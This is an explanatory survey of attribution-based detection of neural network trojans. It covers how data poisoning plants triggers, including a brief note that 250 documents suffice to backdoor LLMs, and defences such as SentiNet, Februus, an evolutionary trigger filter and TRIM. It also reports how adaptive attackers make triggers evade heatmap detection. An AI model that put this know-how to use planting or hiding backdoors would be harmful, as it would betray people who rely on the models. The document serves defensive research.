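# Saliency and attribution methods as detectors of neural network trojans and backdoor triggers

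## Trojans, triggers and attribution maps

A trojan, or backdoor, is a behaviour that someone plants in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the network does its ordinary job about as well as a clean network. An attribution method scores each part of an input by its influence on one output. For an image, the scores can be displayed as a heatmap, or saliency map. Because a working trigger is the part of the input that determines the output, it should score highly on such a map. Whether it does depends a good deal on the kind of trigger and on what is available to the person searching for it.

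Training is expensive, so many users hand it to a contractor or download a finished model and adapt it. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, studied this situation in a programme called TrojAI. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the programme's final report, explains that organisations which acquire models this way may have no access to the training data. In that case they have only the weights and whatever test inputs they can collect.

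### How poisoning plants a trojan

The usual route is data poisoning. The attacker takes some training examples, adds the trigger to them, changes their labels to the output she wants (the target class) and mixes them back in with the rest. Nothing else about training needs to change. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the result as an ordinary training loss with two parts:

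$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{\text{clean}} L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) \; + \; \sum_{\text{poisoned}} L(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_j), t)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network, $L$ the penalty for a wrong answer, $y_i$ the true label of a clean example $x_i$, and $t$ the target class for a poisoned example $\tilde{x}_j$. A large network can make both sums small because the trigger distinguishes poisoned examples from clean ones. In a subtler "clean-label" variant, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged.

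In the best-known case, *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a traffic-sign detector on 8,612 images of US roads. In some of the images, they had pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of a stop sign and relabelled the sign as a speed limit. The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence.

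On clean images, the trojaned detector averaged 89.3% accuracy, against 90.0% for one trained without the trojan. A buyer who tests the model on held-out images would have no reason to object to 89.3%, and testing more clean images would not help, because none of them contains the yellow square that triggers the trojan. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell further, from 88.3% to 82.9%, and to 76.3% in a version triggered by a picture of a bomb. But noticing this drop requires the untrojaned network for comparison, and a buyer who already had that network would have little need for the trojaned one.

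An attacker may also need to poison only a tiny fraction of the training data. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* that around 50 poisoned images were enough to make a pair of glasses act as the trigger in a face-recognition system with some 600,000 images in its dataset. For language models, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. One hundred documents were too few at every model size reported, so the number needed barely grows with the model.

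Researchers measure how well a trojan works by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the target output. Guo and colleagues exclude inputs whose true class is already the target, since these would count as successes even without a trojan. The rate also matters for evaluating attribution, because a heatmap that does not highlight the trigger may be correct when the trigger failed to change the output.

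### Kinds of trigger

For a heatmap the first thing to know about a trigger is where it sits. The simplest kind is a local patch, such as the yellow square or the coloured polygons of the early TrojAI rounds. The attacker chooses a pattern $v$ and a mask $m$, and replaces the pixels of the image $x$ wherever the mask equals 1:

$$\tilde{x}_{ij} = v_{ij} \text{ if } m_{ij}=1, \qquad \tilde{x}_{ij} = x_{ij} \text{ if } m_{ij}=0$$

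An experimenter who planted the patch can score a heatmap against $m$, using it as the ground-truth mask of pixels that contain the trigger. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) used 64 × 64 pixel patches in 224 × 224 pixel images, about 8% of the area. One patch, a smiley emoji, made the network classify images as bullfrogs 95.8% of the time, regardless of their content.

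Other triggers change the whole image. Chen and colleagues blended a faint Hello Kitty cartoon into every pixel, using the rule $\tilde{x} = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$, where $k$ is the cartoon and $\alpha$ sets its strength. TrojAI used Instagram-style colour filters, such as a sepia tone, and Casper and colleagues redrew images in the style of jaguar fur or elephant skin. Some triggers add nothing and instead shift the image's pixels slightly with a fixed, smooth warp. In all of these cases, the mask covers the whole image. A heatmap may still respond to the change, but there is no specific region for it to highlight, so a correct map can look much like a useless one. Reese and colleagues single out the filters because many detection methods assume a compact trigger.

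To plant a natural-object trojan, an attacker relabels training images that already contain a particular object, such as a fork, without pasting anything into them. In the experiments of Casper and colleagues, a fork triggered the label "cicada" and a sandwich triggered "cellphone". These trojans were much weaker than the patch trojans, with success rates between 30.8% and 42.8%. They may also be the most similar to the accidental errors of ordinary models. A heatmap can outline a fork well enough, but the viewer must then judge that the fork should not determine the label, which is harder than noticing a smiley patch on a wallet.

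Most triggers are static, the same in every input. An attacker generates an input-specific trigger from each input, so the trigger varies, and searching many heatmaps for a shared region does not work. There is little evidence on such triggers. In *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) report encountering only one case of a dynamically generated trigger.

Finally, a trigger of any shape may work only on images whose true class is one particular source class. In experiments by Casper and colleagues, a strawberry patch made the network classify red wolves as geese in 92% of cases, and was meant to have no effect on other animals. To limit the effect to wolves, they also put the patch on training images of other classes and left those labels correct. TrojAI added triggers that work only at a certain place in the image or only in a certain colour. With all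 such conditional triggers, the output depends on more than the presence of the patch. In the wolf example it depends on both the wolf and the strawberry, and it is not obvious how an attribution method should divide the credit between them. Someone who tries the patch on the wrong class will also see no misbehaviour to explain.

### Four detection tasks

"Detecting a trojan" can mean at least four things, and a method that does one of them may be no use for the others.

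| Task | What it yields | What the defender must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Flag a triggered input | A yes or no for one input | The model, a stream of inputs that includes triggered ones, and usually clean inputs to set a threshold |
| Locate the trigger | A region of the image, or some words of a text | The model and at least one triggered input |
| Decide whether a model is trojaned | A yes or no, or a probability, for the whole model | The model; often clean inputs; often many other models, clean and trojaned, to train the detector |
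| Recover the trigger | A pattern or a description of it | The model, and usually clean inputs on which to try candidate patterns |

Flagging happens while the system is in use, when the defender does not know which inputs are bad. Guo and colleagues stress speed, because a filter in a self-driving car has to finish before the car reaches the junction. A detector can flag an input based on an odd pattern of outputs without locating the patch.

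Locating a trigger starts with more information, because someone already has an input that contains it, either recorded during an attack or made by an experimenter. Much of the published evidence on heatmaps uses inputs made by experimenters. A good result in these experiments shows that a heatmap can find a trigger in an image known to contain one, but a defender who has only a downloaded model and clean photographs has no such image.

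That defender's problem is the third in the table, and it was TrojAI's main one. The test team built 19,264 models over the programme, roughly half of them trojaned, and released a portion with labels so that competitors could train their detectors. Few buyers could assemble a similar collection. Abad and colleagues found that defences commonly rely on auxiliary models, and they doubt that this is realistic for large networks, which someone would have to train from scratch. Later rounds of TrojAI provided fewer labelled models, in some cases only one clean and one trojaned. Deciding whether a network is trojaned is also difficult because one that keeps confusing two classes may just be inaccurate, and Reese and colleagues report that false alarms of this kind were a problem throughout the programme.

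Trigger recovery provides the most information, since a defender who knows the trigger can test it, filter for it and perhaps train it away. It does not require a triggered input. The standard approach, trigger inversion, uses optimization to search for a small input change that forces a given output. The resulting pattern may work without resembling the attacker's trigger, so forcing the output does not prove that the trigger has been recovered.

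Whoever trains the model can also screen the training set for poisoned examples, but this requires access to the training data, which the buyer of a finished model lacks.

### The basic attribution formulas

Write $S_c(x)$ for the score that a network gives class $c$ on input $x$, before it converts scores into probabilities, and $x_i$ for one part of the input, such as the value of a pixel. The plain gradient is

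$$\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

the rate at which the score moves when that pixel changes slightly. It measures sensitivity. To get something nearer to a contribution, gradient times input multiplies by the pixel's own value:

$$x_i \, \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

This treats the score as a straight line between the pixel's present value and zero, which for a deep network is seldom true. Integrated gradients corrects for the bends. It picks a baseline input $x'$, often a black image, moves in a straight line from there to the real input, and adds up the gradients on the way:

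$$(x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + u(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, du$$

Under mild conditions on the network, these values sum over all pixels to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, the difference in score between the input and the baseline. However, the values depend on the choice of baseline. For example, a black patch receives zero attribution against a black baseline, regardless of its effect on the output.

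Occlusion uses no gradients. It covers a region $R$ with a neutral fill, runs the network again and records the drop:

$$S_c(x) - S_c(x_{\setminus R})$$

where $x_{\setminus R}$ is the input with the region covered. This is the easiest of the four to interpret and can be the slowest, at one run per region; squares 16 pixels wide, laid edge to edge over a 224-pixel image, take 196 runs. Grad-CAM, the heatmap that most trojan studies of images reach for, instead combines gradients with the activations of a late convolutional layer.

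A toy model shows why we would expect these methods to find triggers. Suppose the target class's score is $z = a + 8t$, where $a$ and $t$ are the strengths of the ordinary object and the trigger in the image. When both are present, with $a = 1$ and $t = 1$, the score is 9. The gradients are 1 for the object and 8 for the trigger, and multiplying by the inputs changes neither. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero also gives 1 and 8, which add up to the score, because the slope is the same along the whole path. Covering the object lowers the score by 1, and covering the trigger lowers it by 8. Each method therefore assigns eight ninths of the total attribution to the trigger.

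When the trigger is absent, $t = 0$, and gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion all correctly give it zero because it contributes nothing. The plain gradient still gives 8, because it measures how the score would respond to adding a little of the trigger. The gradients on a clean input can therefore carry some trace of a trojan, though in a real network the slope far from the trigger may be flat or point elsewhere. The agreement among the methods also depends on $z$ being a simple sum, and they can disagree when its parts interact or the score levels off.

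### AUC, and the question for attribution

Most results on detectors are given as an AUC, or area under the curve. The curve plots the share of trojaned models caught against the share of clean models wrongly flagged, as the threshold for an alarm moves from strict to lax. The area under it equals the chance that the detector scores a random trojaned model above a random clean one, with ties counting half. For example, if two trojaned models score 0.9 and 0.4 and two clean ones score 0.5 and 0.1, three of the four trojaned-clean pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. An AUC can also be computed over inputs, or over the pixels of one heatmap, with the pixels inside the ground-truth mask as the positives.

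TrojAI first scored detectors by cross-entropy, which penalizes confident wrong answers very heavily, and competing teams spent their time adjusting and clipping probabilities to avoid the penalty. That experience led TrojAI to adopt AUC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models. But a high AUC does not supply a threshold, which a defender needs when deciding whether to accept or reject a single model.

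Attribution methods can only score an input that somebody supplies, so the inputs available affect which of the four tasks they can do. Casper and colleagues argue on this ground that tools tied to a dataset cannot expose a failure whose cause is missing from the data. The objection has little force for flagging an input or locating a trigger, since the trigger is already in the input and the only doubt is whether the map marks it. A defender who wants to judge a model, or recover its trigger, from clean inputs would have to get the information from attributions less directly.

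## Locating a trigger in an image with Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM is convenient for locating the trigger in an image that the network has just misclassified, because it takes one forward and one backward pass and can produce a heatmap for any class the defender chooses.

### The formula and its resolution

The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a stack of feature maps. Each map is a small grid, and each cell records how strongly one learned pattern appears in the corresponding part of the image. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of map $k$ in cell $(i,j)$, and $Z$ for the number of cells. Grad-CAM first gives each map a weight for class $c$ by averaging the gradient of the class score over all the cells:

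$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the maps with these weights and replaces negative totals by zero:

$$L^c_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Because Grad-CAM averages the gradients over each map, they determine only how much each map counts. The position of the bright spots comes entirely from the activations. Suppose a trojaned network has one map that responds to the lettering on a stop sign and another that responds to a yellow square. For the class "speed limit", their weights are −0.2 and 0.9. A cell over the square, with activations of 0.5 in the lettering map and 2 in the square map, scores −0.1 + 1.8 = 1.7. A cell over the lettering, with activations of 3 and 0, scores −0.6, which Grad-CAM sets to zero. The heatmap for "speed limit" marks the square. For the class "stop", with weights of 0.8 and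 −0.5, the same two cells score zero and 2.4, so the heatmap marks the lettering.

Grad-CAM's grid is coarse. Many networks that take 224-pixel images end in a 7 × 7 grid, so each cell corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide. A square trigger 16 pixels wide that falls entirely inside one cell covers 256 of its 1,024 pixels, or a quarter. If the trigger is centred on a corner where four cells meet, it covers a sixteenth of each. Software usually stretches the grid smoothly to the size of the image for display, which makes the heatmap look finer than it is. Grad-CAM can show roughly where such a trigger is, but not its outline.

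Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, checked whether trojaned networks behave as the toy example suggests. They trained a network on German traffic signs with a small square as the trigger and drew heatmaps for the true class and the target class. On triggered images, the heatmap for the target class lay on the square, and the heatmap for the true class looked different. In a clean network, adding the square hardly changed the heatmaps. The evidence is limited to example heatmaps that the researchers judged by eye, but it supports using the heatmap for the predicted class to locate the trigger. On a triggered image, the predicted class is the target class, so a defender does not need to know the target in advance.

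### SentiNet and the paste test

A heatmap has a brightest region in nearly every image, including clean ones, so brightness alone does not distinguish a trigger from an ordinary feature such as a dog's head. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) addresses this by looking for any small, contiguous pattern that takes over the prediction in many different images. That includes both triggers and adversarial patches, which are patterns that fool a network with no trojan in it.

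SentiNet computes a Grad-CAM heatmap for the class the network predicts for the incoming image and keeps the area where the heatmap exceeds 15% of its maximum. This low cut-off can make the region too large. In one face-recognition example, it covered both the trigger and the face. To trim the region, SentiNet divides the image into segments along its natural edges and patterns, classifies each segment separately, and takes the two classes predicted with the most confidence, excluding the original prediction. It computes a heatmap for each of these classes and removes any overlap from the first region. The remaining area should support only the original prediction. SentiNet also keeps the untrimmed region as a candidate.

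SentiNet then pastes the suspect region onto a set of clean images, 100 in the main experiments, and counts how many of them the network assigns to the class it predicted for the original input. A trigger should produce that class whatever else is in the image, but a dog's ear pasted onto a photograph of a truck will usually leave the prediction at "truck".

Flipped predictions are harder to interpret when the pasted region is large. Half a dog pasted over a truck hides most of the truck, so the network may reasonably classify the image as a dog. SentiNet therefore runs a second test in which it fills the same area of the clean images with an inert pattern, normally random noise, and records the network's average confidence. If confidence stays high, the region was small enough to leave the images recognizable, so any flips in the first test came from its content. The region may have caused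 flips just by hiding what was underneath if confidence collapses.

Each input gets two numbers, the count of flipped predictions and the average confidence under noise, and a trigger should score high on both. To set the boundary, SentiNet computes the same numbers for clean images and fits a curve along the upper edge of the points. It flags any input that lies farther beyond the curve than the average distance of the clean points that fall outside it. The defender needs clean images but no examples of attacks.

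Grad-CAM only proposes what to paste, and the paste test separates a trigger from an ordinary salient object. The difference between the two is one of degree. Chou and colleagues note that a picture of a real toaster, if it is large enough, determines the prediction just as an adversarial patch for "toaster" does. This suggests that the test could also detect a natural-object trojan, such as the fork in Casper and colleagues' experiments, though that trojan's low success rate would make the number of flipped predictions a weaker signal.

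Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on two trojaned networks that other researchers had released. The first recognized faces, and its trigger was a square in the corner of the image. The network misclassified 368 of 400 photographs containing the trigger. SentiNet detected 365 of those and wrongly flagged one of 400 clean photographs. The second network classified road signs, and its trigger was a yellow flower. It misclassified 134 of 145 stop sign images containing the trigger. SentiNet detected 114 and wrongly flagged 19 of the 145 clean images.

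The researchers attribute the weaker result to the road-sign network's coarser heatmaps, which use a 12 × 12 grid, compared with 16 × 16 for the face network. Larger cells are more likely to include irrelevant parts of the sign. This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments also differed in the task, the trigger and the type of network, and the researchers did not test the effect of grid size separately.

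SentiNet was also tested on video of a banana with and without a printed adversarial patch next to it. It detected the patch in 93.7% of the frames that contained it and raised a false alarm in 9.8% of the others. It took about 2.5 seconds per image, which is too slow for a moving car, and spent most of that time dividing the image into segments.

### Februus: removing the region and filling it in

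A self-driving car approaching a stop sign cannot simply discard a suspicious image, because it still has to decide whether to stop. *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) describes a system for this situation. The system removes the most influential region from every input, fills the hole, and passes the repaired image to the same trojaned network. It does this without deciding whether the input contains a trigger.

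To locate the region, Februus computes the Grad-CAM heatmap for the predicted class, scales it to run from 0 to 1, and applies a cut-off. It replaces the selected area with a box of neutral colour, then fills the box using a generative adversarial network, because removing part of the image without restoring it lowered accuracy by as much as 10%. The network learns to produce realistic images by being trained against two other models, one for the whole image and one for the filled patch, which are trained to distinguish its output from real images. The defender trains the system on unlabelled clean images with grey boxes at random places.

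The cut-off determines how much of the image Februus removes. Doan and colleagues set it once for each dataset, choosing the largest removal that kept the loss of accuracy on held-out clean images below 2%. This gave cut-offs of 0.7 for small everyday images (CIFAR-10) and for faces, 0.8 for German traffic signs, and 0.5 for Belgian ones.

The table compares the two systems. SentiNet rejects inputs without repairing them, so its "after" figures count the triggered images that fooled the network and escaped detection, and its mistakes on clean images appear as false alarms instead of lost accuracy.

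| System and test images | Attack success before | Attack success after | Effect on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentiNet, faces | 92.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% wrongly flagged |
| SentiNet, US stop signs | 92.4% | 13.8% | 13.1% wrongly flagged |
| Februus, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.25% | accuracy 90.79% to 90.18% |
| Februus, German traffic signs | 100% | 0.00% | accuracy 96.78% to 95.13% |
| Februus, Belgian traffic signs | 100% | 0.12% | accuracy 97.04% to 95.60% |
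| Februus, faces | 100% | 0.00% | accuracy 91.86% to 91.79% |

These figures date from 2018 and 2019, and the networks and datasets are small by current standards. The Februus results are still impressive, particularly since the system added at most 30 milliseconds per image. On triggered images, it restored the correct answer nearly as often as the network gave it on clean ones. For German signs, accuracy was 96.64% on repaired triggered images and 95.13% on clean images that had gone through the same process. The clean images probably scored lower because Februus removes part of the sign when there is no Post-it note to remove.

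Februus did much worse in later tests by other researchers. *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2024) tested it on three trojaned networks. On German traffic signs with a 2 × 2 pixel yellow block, Februus reduced attack success from 99.18% to 0.49%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 99.97% to 77.02%. On a face network with a British flag as the trigger, attack success fell to 3.48%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.30% to 75.56%. On another face network, with a larger square trigger, 92.83% of attacks still succeeded. According to Zhou and colleagues, Grad-CAM had not covered the whole square, and the part left behind was enough to activate the trojan.

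The numbers from Zhou and colleagues need some caution, partly because they were promoting a rival method. Doan and colleagues set the cut-off so that clean accuracy on held-out images fell by at most 2%, but in the later tests by Zhou and colleagues it fell by about 6 to 23 percentage points. Either Zhou and colleagues did not tune Februus in this way or the rule did not carry over to their networks. The second possibility would be worse for Februus, but the published results do not show which is right. The partial removal of large triggers is a more basic problem, because a defender sets the cut-off using clean images, which contain no information about the trigger's size.

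### Searching inside the heatmap

Zhou and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM alone was unreliable for extracting a whole trigger, because a fixed threshold does not always capture all of an influential object. Their method, the CAM-focus Evolutionary Trigger Filter, uses the heatmap only to narrow the search. It keeps the region where the scaled heatmap exceeds 0.7, encloses it in a rectangle and enlarges the rectangle. The threshold does not have to be exact, since the later steps find the trigger's boundaries.

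An evolutionary algorithm then searches for the best rectangle within this area. It begins with 40 random rectangles, each described by the position of a corner, a height and a width. In every generation it changes each rectangle by adding part of the difference between two others, and it keeps the new version if that scores better. The search runs for at most 100 generations. The score of a rectangle $u$ is

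$$\text{fitness}(u) = 1000\,\text{flag}(u) + 1000\,\text{flips}(u) - \frac{s(u)^2}{S}$$

Here $\text{flag}(u)$ is 1 if the network's prediction changes when the algorithm covers the rectangle with the image's average colour, and 0 otherwise. The second term, $\text{flips}(u)$, is the share of ten clean images whose prediction changes to the input's predicted class when the algorithm pastes the rectangle onto them. The last term penalizes larger rectangles, where $s(u)$ is the area of the rectangle and $S$ is the area of the image.

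The first term is a form of occlusion, and the second is the paste test, used here to guide the search as well as to judge its result. The size penalty serves roughly the same purpose as the noise pattern in SentiNet. For a face image 160 pixels wide, a 40 × 40 pixel rectangle, just large enough for the British flag, receives a penalty of 100 points. An 80 × 80 pixel rectangle receives a penalty of 1,600, which cancels most of the maximum reward of 2,000. A clean image may contain a large region that changes predictions when pasted elsewhere, but the penalty steers the search away from it.

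When the search ends, the filter pastes the rectangle it selected onto clean images again and flags the input as triggered if more than half of the predictions change to the input's class. In the three networks on which Februus had struggled, attack success fell to 0%, 0% and 0.72%, and clean accuracy fell by at most 0.75 percentage points. Since the rectangle contains the attacker's actual pixels, the defender can also use it to repair the network. Zhou and colleagues pasted the extracted triggers onto two clean images per class, kept the correct labels, and trained the networks further on these images. None of the attacks succeeded afterward.

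These results come from the method's designers and cover only patch triggers, but they suggest that much of Februus's trouble came from treating the edge of the heatmap as the edge of the trigger. A rough heatmap was good enough once the paste test could correct it. Zhou and colleagues say the filter could work without the heatmap, which they use to save time.

### TRIM: locating a trigger without Grad-CAM

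Grad-CAM requires the network's gradients and internal activations, which are unavailable to a defender who can only send images to the network and read its predictions. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents TRIM, a defence for this case that locates triggers without a heatmap.

TRIM divides the image into regions with the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose tool for outlining objects. It excludes regions that cover more than a quarter of the image, because these are probably the main object or the background. It removes the remaining regions one at a time, fills each gap with plausible content, and runs the network again. If the prediction changes, it marks the region as suspicious. Finally, it merges all the suspicious regions and fills them in together in the original image. The method is essentially occlusion, but with regions that follow the outlines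 of objects and a realistic fill instead of a plain one. TRIM also stores a numerical description of each region it examines, to save work on later images.

TRIM has no paste test and relies mainly on the size limit to avoid mistaking an important part of a clean image for a trigger, so it may remove a small detail on which a correct prediction depends. Across five attacks on CIFAR-10, average clean accuracy fell from 91.89% to 85.83%, while average attack success fell from 97.94% to 3.77%. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, accuracy fell from 81.58% to 76.81%. TRIM takes around seven seconds to process one of these larger images in its most careful configuration.

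*Beyond Small Patches* uses Grad-CAM only for illustration. In an appendix, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy show heatmaps of a few traffic signs and photographs. The bright area is on the object in the clean image, moves towards the patches in the triggered image, and returns to the object after TRIM is applied. Making these heatmaps required access to the network's internals, which TRIM does not use.

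### Where the assumptions break

Grad-CAM defences work best when the defender has a triggered input and the trigger is small, sits in one place and can determine the output by itself. Defence papers include measurements for several cases where these conditions don't all hold.

The need for a triggered input is the firmest of these conditions. When Xu and colleagues gave their trojaned network clean images, the heatmaps showed little response, even for the target class. The defences avoid this problem by running while the network is in use, when the attacker supplies the triggered input.

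Large triggers weaken each system in a different way. Doan and colleagues enlarged the Post-it note on German traffic signs until it covered 25% of the image. Februus still reduced attack success to 1.93%, but accuracy on the repaired images dropped to 80.61% because the generative model had to fill in too much of the sign. The decline began when the trigger covered about 14% of the image. SentiNet pastes the suspected patch onto clean images, and a large patch hides so much of them that the network's confidence falls when noise replaces the patch's contents, which makes the input look harmless. Chou and colleagues found that large, partly transparent patches, above a size ratio of 0.35, could escape detection and still fool the network 90% of the time. When Zhou and colleagues trained a face network with triggers of random size, between 10 and 50 pixels on each side, 20.8% of attacks still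 succeeded against Februus and 0.38% against their own filter.

Results for several triggers in one image seem to conflict. Doan and colleagues tested a composite trigger, made of separate pieces, and Februus reduced attack success from 100% to 0.32%. Chou and colleagues placed two adversarial patches in each image, and SentiNet's heatmaps found both 97.4% of the time. But when Zhou and colleagues pasted two complete triggers onto each face, 28.5% of attacks survived Februus, and with three triggers 50.9% did. A possible explanation is that removing any piece of a composite trigger may disable it, whereas each complete trigger works alone, so Februus has to remove them all. The evolutionary filter stopped all of these attacks, since it only has to find one trigger to reject the image.

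Evidence is scarcest for triggers that have no single location. Chou and colleagues limited SentiNet to localized patterns, and Doan and colleagues restricted Februus to objects that someone could place in a scene. Zhou and colleagues trained networks with blended, warped and input-specific triggers, but they used them to test repair methods and did not try to locate the triggers. TRIM reduced the success rate of a "blended" attack on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 6.13%. However, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy describe the triggers in that comparison as 3 × 3 pixels, so this one was apparently a blended patch rather than a pattern spread over the whole image. With input-specific triggers, 16.34% of attacks still succeeded after TRIM, the highest rate among the attacks tested.

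A trigger that works only on certain source classes is not dominant in the same way. Doan and colleagues planted such a trojan in a face network, with 50 of its 170 people as sources. Februus reduced attack success on those people from 97.95% to 15.24%, a much poorer result than for ordinary triggers. Accuracy on the repaired images was 83.61%. Removing more of each image could have lowered attack success further, but would also have reduced accuracy further.

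The paste test should perform even worse, although none of these researchers measured it. In the same face network, the trigger also worked on up to 17.7% of images of people outside the 50. If a defender pasted it onto clean photographs spread evenly over all 170 people, at most about 41% of predictions would flip, less than the half that the evolutionary filter requires. A trigger with a single source class, such as the strawberry patch of Casper and colleagues, would flip very few predictions. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that SentiNet's final step assumes a pattern that works across classes, and that patches tied to specific images might require a different test.

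An attacker who knows about the defence can also try to make the trigger less salient. Chou and colleagues optimized adversarial patches both to fool the network and to keep the heatmap away from the patch. At the best balance between the two aims, only about 10% of attempts achieved both. But they were attacking a clean network whose weights they could not change, whereas the author of a trojan controls the training. Doan and colleagues examined this harder case on Belgian traffic signs by changing the training loss to penalize high Grad-CAM scores on triggered images. A weak penalty had little effect on Februus. A strong one lowered both clean accuracy and attack success, and it reduced the network's average confidence in its predictions to below 20%, which would alert a careful buyer.

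## Benchmarks that score heatmaps against a known trigger

A defence such as Februus succeeds if it stops the attack, even if its heatmap marked some of the wrong pixels. Testing the heatmap itself requires knowing which pixels the network relies on, and nobody knows this for an ordinary photograph. A network that recognizes a dog may rely on the ears, the fur or the grass in the background, so a heatmap that highlights the grass could be wrong or could correctly show what the network uses.

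*What Do You See?* (Lin, Lee and Celik, 2020) describes the usual ways around this problem and their drawbacks. Asking people whether a heatmap looks right is slow and subjective. Researchers can also delete the highlighted pixels and see whether accuracy falls, but the damaged images are unlike anything in the training data, so the damage alone may lower accuracy. Retraining the network on damaged images removes that doubt, but it takes a lot of computation and produces a different network from the one under study.

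Planting a trojan makes a heatmap easier to check, because whoever plants the trigger knows which pixels should be highlighted. One of Lin and colleagues' networks labelled any image containing a yellow square as "tench", a kind of fish. When they put the square in the corner of a photograph of a harvester, the heatmap highlighted some hay. A viewer who didn't know about the square might have concluded that the network was using hay to identify tench.

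If adding a trigger patch changes the network's answer, the cause lies somewhere in the patch, but the network may use only part of it. The ground-truth mask therefore shows where a good heatmap should be bright, but may overstate how much of that area should be bright.

### What the scores measure

Write $a_i$ for the value of the heatmap at pixel $i$, and $m_i$ for the mask, which is 1 inside the trigger and 0 elsewhere. Intersection over union, or IoU, first needs a cut-off that turns the heatmap into a marked region $A$. It then divides the area that $A$ shares with the trigger region $M$ by the area that the two cover together:

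$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap M|}{|A \cup M|}$$

Pearson correlation needs no cut-off. It measures how closely the heatmap's values rise and fall with the mask, from −1 to 1:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(m_i - \bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i - \bar m)^2}}$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar m$ are the averages over the image. A third score is the mean distance $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i |a_i - m_i|$ over the $N$ pixels, for which lower is better.

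A 64×64-pixel patch covers 8.2% of a 224×224-pixel image (4,096 of 50,176 pixels). A heatmap that marks exactly half of the patch and nothing else has an IoU of 0.5 and a correlation of about 0.69. One that marks the whole patch plus an equal area of background has the same IoU and a correlation of about 0.67. The table adds other simple maps. Marked pixels are 1 and all others are 0 except where noted.

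| Heatmap | Share of the patch marked | IoU | Correlation | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the patch | 50% | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.041 |
| The patch plus an equal area elsewhere | 100% | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.082 |
| An outline of the patch, 2 pixels wide | 12% | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.072 |
| One pixel inside the patch | 0.02% | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.082 |
| The patch at 1, everything else at 0.1 | 100% | 1.00, with a cut-off above 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.092 |
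| Blank | 0% | 0 | undefined | 0.082 |

The right score depends on what the defender will do with the map. If she only wants to know where to look, the single bright pixel is enough, although its IoU and correlation are close to zero. If she wants to remove the trigger and fill the hole, as Februus does, the half-patch map could leave a working trigger behind, while the map with the extra background would only remove some of the background as well. Yet the two maps have the same IoU, and the half-patch map scores better on both correlation and mean distance. For removal, it is more useful to report the share of the trigger covered and the amount of background lost as separate numbers.

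### Overlap and recovery in 36 trojaned networks

Lin and colleagues trojaned 36 ImageNet models with VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet architectures. In 18 of them, the trigger was a greyscale square 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide, placed in the bottom right corner or at a random position, and it forced a single target class. The other 18 each had eight triggers, differing in texture, colour or shape, for eight target classes. The researchers drew 100 test images and made heatmaps for those on which the attack worked.

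The benchmark compared seven attribution methods. Four use gradients: the plain gradient, guided backpropagation (which discards negative signals during the backward pass), Grad-CAM, and guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the results of the previous two. The other three alter the input and measure how the output changes. Occlusion slides a covering square across the image, and feature ablation changes fixed groups of pixels together. LIME hides different parts of the image, fits a linear model to the resulting outputs, and uses that model's weights as the attributions.

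To get a region from each heatmap, Lin and colleagues ran an edge detector over the heatmap and drew the smallest rectangle that contained every edge. They then used three metrics. The first is the IoU between this rectangle and the one around the true trigger. For the other two, they replaced the pixels inside the detected rectangle with those of the original image $x$, which gives a recovered image $\hat x$. The recovering rate is the share of recovered images that the network $F$ assigns to their true class $y$, and the recovering difference is the number of pixels that are still wrong, relative to the number of nonzero pixels in the original:

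$$\text{RR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[F(\hat x_n) = y_n], \qquad \text{RD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\lVert x_n - \hat x_n\rVert_0}{\lVert x_n\rVert_0}$$

Here $N$ is the number of test images. A high recovering rate and a low recovering difference are good, but only the IoU penalizes a rectangle for being too big. A rectangle around the entire image restores the original exactly, so it gets the best possible recovering rate and recovering difference.

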